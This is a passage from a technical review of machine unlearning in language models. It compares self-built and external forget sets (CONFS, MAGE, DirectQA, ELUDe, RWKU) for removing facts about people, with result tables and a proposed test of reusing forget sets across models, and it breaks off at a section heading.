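| False | An error both models make | An error only the original model makes |

Kim and colleagues found more damage when the forget set included facts the model did not know. Li and colleagues replaced correct statements with the model's own errors and found little change. Both results make sense if the effect of unlearning a statement depends on whether the model tends to produce it. Li and colleagues suggest that a match with the model's memorised patterns may matter more than accuracy. Neither study tested errors that only another model makes. These should act much like unknown facts, since the model being unlearned has nothing specific to unlearn.

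Differences in method could also explain the flat result. Because MAGE's loss covers only the target's name, a question that wrongly asks which artist released "Blank Space" in 2012 lowers the probability of "Taylor Swift" much as the correct question does. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the model had to unlearn whole sentences stating the unfamiliar facts. If the format matters this much, a developer might reduce the harm from a borrowed list by rewriting its questions so that the person's name is the answer, provided the new model would give that name. Nobody has tested this, and it would not help with facts the list omits.

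GA also had a modest effect in Li and colleagues' experiments, which left less room for differences between the mixtures. In their main test on LLaMA-2-7b-chat, it lowered the score on questions about the targets from 0.68 to 0.54 and the score on neighbouring knowledge from 0.69 to 0.64. They trained only a small set of added weights, whereas Kim and colleagues updated the whole model in their TOFU experiments. A longer or more aggressive run might have shown clearer differences.

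### Coverage of what the model knows

The evidence on omitted facts is more consistent. Ma and colleagues compared two forget sets of 20 question-answer pairs each for each of 20 invented authors. One set contained the pairs the model had learned. The other was self-built with DirectQA, which kept only pairs the model confirmed in five repeated checks.

They measured success with TOFU's forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the author. The test compares how much more likely each model is to give correct answers than false ones, and a high value means it does not detect a difference between the models. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, along with the probability of correct answers about other invented authors, which was 0.99 before unlearning.

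| Method | Forget quality, learned pairs | Forget quality, self-built pairs | Other authors, learned pairs | Other authors, self-built pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| GA with a retain set | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| GA with a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| NPO with a retain set | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Refusal training | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

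Every method did better with the learned pairs. NPO was the best method with those pairs but the worst with the self-built ones, and its results on Phi-1.5 were similar (0.51 and 0.08). The individual values are rough because a test on so few questions has little power. Even before unlearning, Llama-2's score was 0.03.

The two forget sets were the same size, so these runs also come close to the control that Kim and colleagues' experiment lacks. With GA, unlearning the self-built pairs damaged answers about other authors much more than unlearning the learned pairs did, with or without a retain set. With NPO, the damage was about equal, but unlearning the self-built pairs also removed far less of what the model knew about the target author. Answers about that author kept a probability of 0.51, compared with 0.03 after unlearning the learned pairs. The comparison is not exact, because Ma and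 colleagues took each result at the first peak in forget quality, so the number of training steps may have varied. They also did not count how many of the self-built pairs were false or unfamiliar to the model.

The choice of forget set made little difference to refusal training, evidently because the model started refusing questions about nearly all the invented authors. After training on one author's learned pairs, its ROUGE score on the other authors fell from 0.98 to 0.08. Training on the self-built pairs lowered it to 0.14. A borrowed forget set might look successful with this method because blanket refusal also hides the facts that the set omits.

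To study coverage more directly, Ma and colleagues replaced 25%, 50%, 75% and finally all of the self-built pairs with learned ones, keeping the total at 20. They matched every pair in the forget set with the most similar pair in the target set $T$, and defined

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}m(t),$$

where $m(t)$ is the highest similarity among the pairs matched with $t$, or zero if there are none. The original self-built sets had an average coverage of 0.31. If a typical match scores about 0.9, this means they touched on roughly seven of the 20 learned pairs. As coverage rose from 0.31 to 1, forget quality improved for most methods, while the model's general performance stayed about the same.

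Each replacement could also remove an error and restore the exact wording from fine-tuning, so some of the improvement may come from better wording rather than coverage. Similarity is also a loose standard, since a pair that asks about the author's birthplace but gives the wrong city could still score well.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern with real people. Their main experiments required a forget set to cover at least about 90% of the model's memory graph. When they relaxed it, unlearning became weaker, while scores on neighbouring knowledge stayed fairly stable. Their measure counts only what the model mentioned in response to open-ended questions, so even a forget set with full coverage could leave out facts that a direct question would retrieve.

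Facts can also survive when the forget set does include them. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing et al., 2025) tested 13 unlearning methods on rephrased questions, reversed questions and questions one step of reasoning away. For example, a model that has unlearned the name of Prince Charles's son should no longer be able to name Prince William's father. The methods generally did poorly on these questions. This may be partly because they were tuned to preserve utility, so some removed little even on the original questions. After GA on ten TOFU authors, the answers to the original questions still had a probability of 83%. Even so, if unlearning a fact often leaves it available through another question, there is little reason to expect it to remove a different fact about the same person.

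In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed hazardous knowledge from a 7-billion-parameter model with two methods, one of them NPO. Neither hiding up to 30% of the tokens in the training texts nor having a language model rewrite the texts made much difference. Performance deteriorated noticeably when more than 30% was hidden. Hiding some words damages a forget set much less than leaving a subject out altogether, because the remaining words still indicate what each text is about. The result suggests that a forget set built for another model can tolerate some rewording, although the plain rewrites in this study came from the target model itself, not a different one.

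Developers can improve coverage by making the forget set larger, but the amount of questioning required grows quickly. Ma and colleagues needed about six rounds of questioning to collect 20 pairs per author and 36 rounds to collect 40, and coverage rose only from 0.31 to 0.41. The larger sets improved forget quality but reduced general performance for every method except refusal training. Another model's list might provide additional facts with less work if the developer first asks the new model each question and drops the ones it cannot answer. CONFS, the method Kim and colleagues propose for building forget sets, checks the model's own statements in a similar way. Such a check would remove most of the unknown facts from a borrowed list, but also some that the model has stored but failed to recall. It would not find facts missing from the list, so the developer would still have to question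 the new model about the person.

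## Self-built and external forget sets compared on one model

A developer who cannot see the training data can list facts about a person by asking the target model, which gives a self-built forget set, or by using an outside source such as Wikipedia or a stronger model, which gives an external one. If models differ as much as Li and colleagues believe, a self-built set should fit its own model better. Several groups have used different forget sets to remove the same people from the same model. These comparisons help separate the benefit of asking the target model from the benefit of building the list carefully, though none of them reuses a forget set on a second model.

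### From open answers to checked questions

CONFS, the method Kim and colleagues propose, starts with only a person's name. In the first step, the "confession", a prompt asks the target model for a numbered list of everything it remembers about the person, including less common details. CONFS repeats this five times at a temperature of 0.7 and pools the answers.

GPT-4o then turns each claim into a triplet with the person as its subject. One claim about Donald Trump gives his education as "Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, B.S. in Economics". This claim contains more than one fact, so GPT-4o splits it into smaller triplets that the model can unlearn separately.

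The next step, "reconfession", looks for details that the open answers left out. GPT-4o checks whether the object of each triplet has a further attribute worth asking about. If the target model named a book the person wrote, for example, the attribute could be its publication year. CONFS then asks the target model for the attribute, and the model either gives a value or answers "UNKNOWN". Each triplet gets at most one follow-up question, so the questioning stays close to the person.

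GPT-4o writes one question for each simple triplet, with the object as the answer. For each extended triplet, it writes two questions, one with the book as the answer and one with the year. Most of these questions name the person and ask for a fact, such as the profession of an author's father. MAGE's questions instead give a fact and ask for the person's name.

The last step is a consistency filter. The target model answers each question $q$ five more times, and a small classifier estimates the probability that each new answer $a_j$ contradicts the answer $a$ in the forget set. CONFS keeps the pair if

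$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}P_{\text{contradiction}}(a,a_j)<0.7.$$

This test is lenient. If the classifier's estimates are all close to 0 or 1, a pair passes even when three of the five new answers contradict it.

### From graph paths to questions

MAGE does without a second model. On its random walks through the graph of what the target model mentions, it moves from node $u$ to node $v$ with probability

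$$p(v\mid u)\propto \frac{w(u,v)}{1+\mathrm{vis}(v)},$$

where $w(u,v)$ is the weight of the edge and $\mathrm{vis}(v)$ counts earlier visits to $v$. In the earlier example, the edges from "Blank Space" to the album, the producer and the award weighed 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The first walk to reach the song moves on to the album half the time. After three visits to the album, one to the producer and none to the award, the probabilities become 29%, 43% and 29%.

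MAGE limits walks to a length of five and discards any whose edges have an average weight below 0.3. Because the weights leaving a node add up to 1, this rule favours items that lead to only a few others. If a model mentions 20 things about a singer equally often, every first step from her name weighs 0.05. A walk of five nodes would then be kept only if its other three edges averaged about 0.38 or more. The rule could therefore remove a lot of material about the people a model has memorised the most about.

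When asked to write a sentence linking two nodes on a surviving walk, the target model can answer "UNKNOWN" if it is not confident that the connection is real. For the neighbour set, MAGE starts from items close to the singer, avoids walks that pass through her, and writes questions with answers such as "Ed Sheeran". Unlike CONFS, MAGE does not check the answers by asking the model the finished questions.

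### Simpler ways to build a forget set

In DirectQA, the target model writes and verifies its own question-answer pairs without the graph or the triplets. In Kim and colleagues' simpler free-recall baseline, the model writes as many question-answer pairs as it can, each with a single value as its answer, and there is no separate check.

Papers differ on how the RWKU forget set is made. Kim and colleagues say the target model writes factual text about the person, whereas Li and colleagues say GPT-4 writes questions from Wikipedia passages, and an open model and human checkers then filter the questions. The second account resembles how Jin and colleagues made RWKU's test questions, so it is unclear whether the RWKU set in Li and colleagues' experiments is self-built or external.

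ELUDe is clearly an external forget set. Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) built it in *OPT-OUT* for 20 people whose Wikipedia pages are among the most viewed. They gave GPT-4o one paragraph at a time, told it to write as many question-answer pairs as possible, and removed near-duplicates, which left 15,651 pairs, or about 780 per person. For each person, they also chose ten neighbours, who are people whose pages link to and from that person's page, and made 90,954 pairs about the neighbours in total.

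Choi and colleagues picked popular pages because models have probably memorised their contents, but they did not filter the individual facts through a target model. The neighbour data was essential for preserving general performance. When they ran NPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with only the forget set, its average score on eight general benchmarks fell from 64.7 to 37.5. With the neighbour data added as retain data, the average was 62.8, and their measure of forgetting was only slightly lower, at 82.6 instead of 89.7.

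### Results for eight famous people

Li and colleagues compared four forget sets on Llama-2-7b-chat, using the eight people who appear in both RWKU and ELUDe. They kept the number of training steps roughly equal, so larger forget sets did not get more training. The table gives results for NPO and for GA with a penalty for changed predictions on other data. In each group, the first score is ROUGE-L on questions about the targets, the second is ROUGE-L on questions about their neighbours, and the third is for TriviaQA, a general trivia benchmark.

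| Forget set | Targets, NPO | Neighbours, NPO | Trivia, NPO | Targets, GA with penalty | Neighbours, GA with penalty | Trivia, GA with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.406 | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.406 |
| MAGE | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.166 | 0.541 | 0.616 | 0.329 |
| ELUDe | 0.369 | 0.453 | 0.153 | 0.548 | 0.632 | 0.315 |
| RWKU | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.405 | 0.529 | 0.644 | 0.372 |
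| DirectQA | 0.684 | 0.679 | 0.466 | 0.631 | 0.665 | 0.452 |

With NPO, MAGE removed the most knowledge about the targets and ELUDe removed almost as much, while the RWKU set had little effect and DirectQA had no effect. MAGE also had the lowest target score with plain GA and with GA plus ordinary training on other data. Li and colleagues conclude that self-built data can perform about as well as data from external sources, which is a fair reading of the target scores.

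The other columns show that the model also lost a lot of knowledge it was supposed to keep. NPO with MAGE lowered the neighbour score from 0.690 to 0.404, and the damage went well beyond neighbours. On short direct questions, the score for the targets fell by 71% (from 0.672 to 0.198), while the TriviaQA score fell by 59%. With ELUDe, the corresponding drops were 60% and 62%. Much of the apparent forgetting of eight people could therefore be a general loss of the ability to answer factual questions. This loss barely shows up in multiple-choice tests. With MAGE, the score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, fell only from 0.424 to 0.412.

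Some of what the model seemed to forget was also still accessible. After NPO with MAGE, the model scored 0.373 on adversarial prompts, nearly twice its score on direct questions. Role play or a question in another language could presumably have retrieved facts that a plain question did not.

The ranking changes with the unlearning method. Under GA with the penalty, the RWKU set had a lower target score than MAGE and higher scores on neighbours and trivia, so it was the better choice there, whatever its origin. The gap between MAGE and ELUDe is also small for an average over eight people, and Li and colleagues do not report how much the results varied from person to person. DirectQA's failure under NPO is a much larger effect, and the target model wrote that forget set itself.

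### Results for invented authors

TOFU allows a more direct check of the forget sets, because the experimenters know what the model learned. Kim and colleagues built forget sets for 20 authors and compared them with the 400 question-answer pairs that taught the model about them. For each item, a program found the three most similar items about the same author in the other set, and GPT-4o judged whether any of them stated the same fact. Recall is the share of the 400 learned pairs that a forget set covers, precision is the share of its items that match a learned pair, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. When they compared the learned pairs with themselves, F1 was 0.983, so the judge's errors lowered the score only slightly.

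| Forget set | Items | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 392 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| RWKU-style | 4,000 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| CONFS without follow-ups or filter | 634 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| CONFS without filter | 757 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| CONFS | 300 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

All the sets in the table are self-built, but their quality varies widely. The follow-up questions added only about three percentage points of recall. Most of the advantage over free recall existed before those questions were asked, so it probably came from asking the open question five times and splitting the answers into single facts. The filter then removed 457 of 757 items and almost doubled precision without reducing recall. Before filtering, CONFS items matched the learned pairs less often than RWKU-style items did.

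A large forget set can still be narrow. About 1,030 of the 4,000 RWKU-style items matched something the model had learned, but they covered only about 63 of the 400 pairs, or roughly 16 items per covered pair. CONFS covered about 150 pairs with 300 items. The RWKU-style questions are broad, for example about how an author's writing style developed, and leave out many specific facts.

The damage to the rest of the model, described earlier, follows the same order. The loss on other authors rose most with free recall, where 91% of the items were outside the learned pairs, and least with CONFS, where 54% were.

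An F1 of 0.40 understates CONFS's performance, because CONFS splits facts across items and the judge gives credit only if one item covers a whole answer. Kim and colleagues checked the missed pairs by hand and found that more than half had at least one of their facts in the CONFS set. Together with the 38% that matched fully, this means CONFS at least partly covered 69% or more of the learned pairs.

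That figure is too high, though. One learned answer gives Tehran as the birthplace of the author Behrouz Rohani, but the CONFS question about Tehran asks where he lives. Training on that question might not make the model forget his birthplace.

Kim and colleagues then used each forget set to make the model unlearn the 20 authors. The table gives the length-adjusted probability of correct answers about these authors and about others. Both probabilities were 0.99 before unlearning.

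| Forget set | Targets, GA | Others, GA | Targets, GA with retain set | Others, GA with retain set | Targets, NPO | Others, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned pairs | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.448 | 0.843 | 0.318 | 0.353 |
| CONFS | 0.372 | 0.621 | 0.521 | 0.781 | 0.443 | 0.681 |
| RWKU-style | 0.385 | 0.368 | 0.633 | 0.768 | 0.634 | 0.580 |
| Free recall | 0.540 | 0.527 | 0.716 | 0.759 | 0.562 | 0.454 |

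CONFS had the best results of the three self-built sets with every method in the table. With GA and NPO it was also more selective than the learned pairs, because unlearning with those pairs reduced answers about other authors almost as much as answers about the targets. This suggests that a good match with the model's knowledge is not all that counts, since no forget set could match it better than the pairs the model learned from. The difference may come from the wording. TOFU answers are full sentences in a style that all 200 authors share, and GA on those sentences also makes the style less likely, while CONFS answers are mostly short values such as a city. With a retain set to protect the shared style, the learned pairs were the most selective.

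CONFS and free recall both use short, single-value answers and produced sets of similar size, so short answers do not explain why CONFS did better. The two sets differ mainly in how much of the model's knowledge they cover and how many of their items the model never learned.

Refusal training again hid the differences between forget sets. With every set, including the learned pairs, the ROUGE score on questions about other authors fell from 0.98 to 0.04 or less because the model refused nearly everything.

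In a small TOFU test of MAGE, Li and colleagues removed two authors from Llama-2. NPO lowered the probability of correct answers about them from 0.995 to 0.036 with the learned pairs, 0.073 with MAGE and 0.439 with DirectQA. MAGE removed far more than DirectQA but did more harm to unrelated knowledge. A combined score for questions about real authors fell from 0.167 to 0.038 with MAGE and 0.082 with DirectQA, but rose to 0.240 with the learned pairs. A similar score for world facts fell from 0.051 to 0.005 with MAGE. These losses resemble the one on TriviaQA and fit the theory that forget-set items a model never learned cause broad damage. MAGE's graph for one TOFU author, for example, contained an invented birth year and several invented books.

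### What a new forget set costs

MAGE needed 88 rounds of up to ten queries to build the graph for an average famous person, and writing the questions takes additional queries. If a walk has at most five nodes, 200 walks contain up to 800 neighbouring pairs, and each pair needs one prompt for the sentence and another for the question. That could add as many as 1,600 queries for a famous person, although the weight rule discards some walks and repeated pairs may not need new text.

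Kim and colleagues timed CONFS on one Nvidia H200 graphics processor. It took 244 seconds to build a forget set for one TOFU author.

| Stage | Model doing the work | Seconds per author |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | Target model | 22.0 |
| Turning claims into triplets | GPT-4o | 21.0 |
| Splitting triplets | GPT-4o | 68.0 |
| Follow-up questions | Target model | 11.6 |
| Writing the questions | GPT-4o | 31.1 |
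| Consistency filter | Target model and classifier | 90.0 |

An unlearning run took about ten minutes on the same hardware, so rebuilding the forget set for one person is not a serious obstacle. Large batches take longer, with 20 authors needing about 82 minutes. A celebrity would take longer than an invented author, because the time depends on how many facts the model gives. A company can also avoid sending personal claims to GPT-4o. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, F1 fell only from 0.40 to 0.38 and 0.37, respectively.

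The breakdown also shows roughly how long it would take to check a list built for another model. Running only the filter on the questions written for the first model would take about 90 seconds instead of 244. Adding the open questions, to find facts missing from the list, would take another 22 seconds, plus the time to process any new claims.

The same filter would work on an external list, but it would take longer. CONFS had about 38 questions per author before filtering, so the filter needed about 190 answers for each author. ELUDe has around 780 questions per person, so the filter would need 3,900 answers per person, which would take about half an hour at the same speed.

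### Whether the source matters

The eight-person comparison gives little support to the idea that a forget set works better because the target model wrote it. MAGE and DirectQA are both self-built and had opposite results with NPO, while the external ELUDe set performed much like MAGE. MAGE and ELUDe are both designed to cover a person thoroughly, MAGE with hundreds of queries and ELUDe with hundreds of questions from an encyclopedia.

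*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka et al., 2025) makes a stronger case for self-built data. Its training data comes from the target model. The original model writes explanatory sentences about the person once at the start, and the partly trained model generates a new list of triplets in each later round. The original model checks the triplets, and training lowers the probability of the fact given the name. Because the triplets change, later rounds can pick up facts that earlier ones missed. For Jesus Christ, the first triplets covered central facts such as his birthplace, and later ones were more peripheral.

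They compared this with GA on the full Wikipedia articles of 30 people. The tests included only questions the original model could answer, and training stopped once the model could no longer name the person or supply the facts. The methods are therefore best compared by the share of questions about other people that the model still answered correctly at that point, which the table shows.

| Material for GA | Naming others, Mistral-7B | Facts about others, Mistral-7B | Naming others, Llama-3.1-8B | Facts about others, Llama-3.1-8B |
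|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 9.3% | 12.4% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| Self-written sentences | 17.0% | 33.1% | 30.2% | 54.8% |
| Self-written sentences and triplets | 69.8% | 84.0% | 49.3% | 70.3% |

The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the source, since both use ordinary prose and the same unlearning method. Self-written prose did clearly less damage, though Llama still gave 4% of the targets' facts with sentences alone, so its second row makes the method look slightly better than it is. A whole Wikipedia article also contains far more text about other people, places and events than a model's own summary, and GA lowers the probability of all of it. A short external biography would have been a fairer comparison.

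Adding the triplets helped Mistral much more than changing the source of the prose. Yamashita and colleagues attribute this partly to the match between self-generated material and the model's knowledge, but their TOFU experiment casts doubt on this explanation. The rival GA run there used the same text that had taught the model about the authors, so it also matched the model's knowledge. Yet after that run, Llama could answer only 4.1% of the factual questions about other authors, compared with 61.1% after unlearning with the self-built material. As with CONFS and the learned pairs, short targets that isolate one fact seem to cause less damage than long passages, regardless of who wrote them.

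Yamashita and colleagues also tested coverage directly. By default, the triplets captured 38% of the facts that Mistral had memorised about a person and 43% of those that Llama had memorised. When the prompts covered a fixed list of relation types, such as occupation and place of birth, coverage rose to about 87% in both models. Training again continued until the targets were forgotten, but Llama kept 85.7% of the facts about other people instead of 70.3%, and Mistral kept 89.1% instead of 84.0%. The list came from the same dataset as the question templates in the test, which may have made it unusually suitable. Still, it contains no facts about anyone, so a developer could use the same list for every model and have each model generate its own answers.

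The accuracy of the triplets had a less consistent effect. When GPT-4o, rather than the original model, checked the triplets, the share of true ones rose from 55% to 97% for Llama and from 69% to 96% for Mistral. Llama then kept more of its knowledge about other people, but Mistral kept less.

Triplets alone were not enough, even with thorough questioning. In one version, training continued until Mistral produced no valid triplets about the person. It still answered 24% of the questions about the person's facts and named the person from a description 80% of the time. A model that no longer gives facts in response to an open prompt may therefore still retain many of them, and training it to withhold facts about a name does little to stop it from producing the name from a description.

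*Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compared sources of text for making a model forget everything outside a chosen field such as medicine. The measure of success was how rarely the model complied with harmful requests. Text that the model generated itself worked better than passages from Wikipedia or the Pile, a large mixed corpus. This supports self-built data, but only for this kind of broad forgetting, where the aim is to cover whatever the model tends to produce.

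Self-generated text had to be varied to work well. In Llama-3.2-1B, sampling at a temperature of 2.0 reduced the success rate of harmful requests to between 0 and 0.3% on four test sets. At 0.7, which gives more predictable text, the rate was between 17% and 31%. Sasaki and colleagues also found that shortening the generated user prompts from 64 tokens to 16 raised the success rate of disguised harmful requests from almost zero to between 33% and 40%. The model wrote the text in every case, so these differences come from how much of the range of its possible output the text covered.

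The experiments favour forget sets that cover a person broadly, state one fact at a time and leave out facts the model has not memorised. Questioning the target model is one way to build such a set, and the developer has to test the model in some way to identify which facts to leave out. But no experiment compared CONFS with an external list that had passed through the same filter, which would show whether the facts themselves need to come from the target model. An encyclopedia may well provide a better starting list than the model's answers for a celebrity, but the developer would have to question the model anyway for the woman with one short Wikipedia article.

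## One forget set applied to several models

A direct test of transfer would build one forget set from model A and another from model B, both about the same people, and use each set on both models. This takes only four unlearning runs per person and separates three effects that simpler comparisons mix up. Unlearning may be easier on one model than the other, whichever set is used. One set may work better than the other on both models. Each set may also work best on the model it came from, and only this effect would make it worthwhile to rebuild the set for each model.

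Let $u(S,M)$ be the drop in model $M$'s score on questions about the person after unlearning with set $S$. The average advantage of a model's own set, after removing the other two effects, is

$$H=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[u(S_A,A)-u(S_B,A)+u(S_B,B)-u(S_A,B)\big].$$

Suppose A's score falls by 30 points with its own set and by 26 with B's, while B's score falls by 17 points with its own set and by 14 with A's. $H$ is then 3.5 points, while the average gap between the models is 12.5. Rebuilding the set for each model would help a little, but most of the difference in results would come from the models themselves.

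A fair test also needs three controls. Two lists from the same model can differ a lot, so the experimenters should build each set twice to measure how much results vary when the model stays the same. They should compare runs that do equal damage to neighbouring knowledge, because a more aggressive run will seem to forget more. The test questions should include facts that both models know and facts that only one knows. If A's set fails on B only for facts A doesn't know, B needs a longer list. If facts known to both models also survive, the problem is more likely to be the wording of the examples or the training settings.

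Several published experiments include parts of this design, but none deliberately swaps self-built forget sets between models. Some use one external forget set on two models, and others use the same recipe on several models.

### The same external set on Llama-2 and Phi-3

Li and colleagues repeated their comparison of forget sets on Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. ELUDe, the external set that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia, is the same for Llama-2 and Phi-3, while MAGE and DirectQA build a new set from each model's answers. The table shows how far unlearning lowered the ROUGE-L score on questions about the targets. The scores before unlearning were similar, at 0.678 for Llama-2 and 0.695 for Phi-3.

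| Method | ELUDe, Llama-2 | MAGE, Llama-2 | DirectQA, Llama-2 | ELUDe, Phi-3 | MAGE, Phi-3 | DirectQA, Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.108 | 0.141 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| NPO | 0.309 | 0.348 | -0.006 | 0.138 | 0.164 | 0.022 |
| GA with ordinary training on other data | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| GA with a penalty for changed predictions | 0.130 | 0.137 | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.040 |

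With NPO, replacing ELUDe with a rebuilt MAGE set improved the result by 0.039 on Llama-2 and 0.027 on Phi-3. The gap between the two models was much larger, at 0.171 with ELUDe and 0.184 with MAGE. For every method in the table, the gap between the models when using ELUDe was more than twice the effect of switching to MAGE on either model.

A forget set rebuilt from Phi-3 did not noticeably narrow the gap with any method. It should have done so if ELUDe worked badly on Phi-3 because of a mismatch with what Phi-3 had memorised. MAGE may have built a worse set from Phi-3 than from Llama-2, which would hide some of the benefit of a better match. But the simplest explanation is that Phi-3 was harder to change with these training settings. Li and colleagues give one learning rate per method for these experiments, so both models presumably trained at the same rate. A rate that suits Llama-2 may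 be too low for Phi-3.

MAGE also lost to other sets in two of the four Phi-3 comparisons. When GA included ordinary training on other data, ELUDe removed about twice as much as MAGE but did more damage. The TriviaQA score fell from 0.399 to 0.286 with ELUDe and rose to 0.441 with MAGE. When GA used the penalty instead, DirectQA removed more than MAGE and had higher scores on neighbours (0.609 versus 0.575) and trivia (0.375 versus 0.297), although it had been the weakest of these sets with every method on Llama-2. A developer who chose how to build a forget set by testing on one model could therefore make the wrong choice for another.

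Rebuilding the forget set worked best with NPO on Phi-3. MAGE removed slightly more than ELUDe and lowered the score on neighbouring knowledge only from 0.604 to 0.592, whereas ELUDe lowered it to 0.540. But neither set made Phi-3 forget the eight target people selectively, since the trivia score fell by about 60% with both sets while the score on direct questions about the targets fell by only 30%. The averages cover only those eight people, so differences of 0.03 between sets may be partly noise.

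### Models differ even when the forget set fits both

TOFU is a useful control because two models fine-tuned on the same invented authors have been taught the same facts, so the question-answer pairs from that fine-tuning suit both equally well. To make Llama-2-7B and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B unlearn two of the authors, Li and colleagues used the pairs about them. The table shows the length-adjusted probability of the correct answers.

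| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.774 |
| GA | 0.035 | 0.300 |
| NPO | 0.036 | 0.220 |
| GA with ordinary training on other data | 0.103 | 0.291 |
| GA with a penalty for changed predictions | 0.471 | 0.167 |

With plain GA, the probability fell by 96% in the larger model and 61% in the smaller one. With the penalty, it fell less in the larger model (53%) than in the smaller one (78%). Since both models had learned from exactly these pairs, a mismatch in the list of facts cannot explain the difference. The smaller model had learned the answers less thoroughly, which may partly explain the difference, but does not explain why the method changes which model has the larger drop.

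This makes a failed transfer hard to interpret. If a forget set works well on model A and badly on model B, unlearning might have gone just as badly on B with a set that suited it perfectly. Only a run on B with its own set can show whether the borrowed set was the problem.

### Wikipedia text on LLaMA3 and Phi-3

The strongest evidence for rebuilding comes from Jin and colleagues. In their RWKU experiments, LLaMA3 8B and Phi-3-mini each wrote descriptions of the famous people. For comparison, they also ran GA on both models using the same descriptions from the people's Wikipedia pages. They unlearned one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people. The table gives the scores when training could change all of a model's parameters.

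| Score | Before unlearning | After GA on Wikipedia text | After GA on the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, targets | 79.6 | 41.4 | 41.9 |
| LLaMA3, neighbours | 90.7 | 68.1 | 79.0 |
| LLaMA3, trivia | 53.5 | 41.9 | 52.5 |
| Phi-3, targets | 51.8 | 42.2 | 21.6 |
| Phi-3, neighbours | 58.3 | 54.6 | 50.2 |
| Phi-3, trivia | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.4 |

On LLaMA3, the two kinds of text removed the same amount, though the model's own text did less damage. On Phi-3, the Wikipedia text lowered the score on the targets by 9.6 points and the model's own text by 30.2. The pattern was similar when training changed only a small set of added weights, with the Wikipedia text having almost no effect on Phi-3 (a score of 51.6) and the model's own text having a modest one (44.8).

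Jin and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia text covers more about each person but includes a lot of irrelevant material, while a model's own text is probably closer to what it has memorised. The first point does not depend on differences between models, since a Wikipedia page would be just as full of irrelevant material for LLaMA3. The extra damage to LLaMA3's neighbour and trivia scores fits this.

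The Wikipedia text probably didn't fail on Phi-3 for lack of relevant facts, because the test questions also came from Wikipedia and the text probably contained many of the tested facts. Jin and colleagues also measured Phi-3's loss on separate passages about the targets. The loss rose from 206 to 642 after GA on the Wikipedia text, but only to 295 after GA on Phi-3's own text. GA on the Wikipedia text therefore made such passages far less likely under Phi-3 but left most of its answers intact.

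This suggests that the wording failed to carry over, rather than the list of facts. Phi-3 may store the facts in a way that encyclopedia prose does not reach very well. If so, a developer could keep the facts from Wikipedia and have Phi-3 restate the ones it knows in its own words. Running GA on Phi-3 with LLaMA3's descriptions would help check this. If those descriptions worked nearly as well as Phi-3's own, text written by any language model might be good enough. If they worked as badly as Wikipedia, the case for rebuilding the data for each model would be much stronger.

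The result also needs to be reconciled with the ELUDe comparison, in which an external set did almost as well on Phi-3 as a rebuilt one. ELUDe draws on Wikipedia too, but GPT-4o had turned the pages into short question-answer pairs, which could have removed most of the disadvantage of encyclopedia prose. This is a guess, because the experiments also differ in other ways, including the number of people and the amount of training.

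### A possible transfer test by accident

Kim and colleagues may have tested transfer without intending to. They used LLaMA-2-7B-Chat to compare CONFS with the "benchmark-provided" forget set for ten of RWKU's famous people. Jin and colleagues ran their unlearning experiments only on LLaMA3 and Phi-3. If the set was text from those experiments, LLaMA-2 was unlearning with text written by another model.

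Kim and colleagues do not say which model wrote the set. If the target model wrote it, as their description of RWKU implies, then LLaMA-2 wrote both sets, and the comparison does not test transfer between models.

| Method | Forget set | Targets, fill in the blank | Targets, questions | Neighbours, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.475 | 0.521 | 0.523 |
| GA | RWKU | 0.109 | 0.065 | 0.347 |
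| GA | CONFS | 0.106 | 0.060 | 0.354 |
| NPO | RWKU | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.350 |
| NPO | CONFS | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.355 |
| Refusal training | RWKU | 0.454 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| Refusal training | CONFS | 0.433 | 0.368 | 0.488 |

With GA and NPO, the two sets worked almost equally well. If another model wrote the RWKU set, this is evidence that such a set can work as well as one built with some care from the target model. But the unlearning was so strong that neither set had much room to do better, and it also lowered the score on neighbouring knowledge by about a third.

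The results also agree more closely than one would expect from two different sets of text. After NPO, the loss-based scores used to test whether passages were in the training data were identical to three decimal places, both for passages about the targets (-4.600) and for unrelated ones (-2.449). The comparison should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

With refusal training, the RWKU set had no effect on direct questions about the targets, while CONFS lowered the score from 0.521 to 0.368. The most likely reason is the style of the questions. For Donald Trump, the RWKU-style set asks how his communication style affected public trust, whereas CONFS asks for his father's full name. A model that learns to refuse essay questions about a person may still answer the short factual questions used in the test. This problem could arise whichever model wrote the questions, and a developer could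 fix it by rewriting them.

### One recipe on six models

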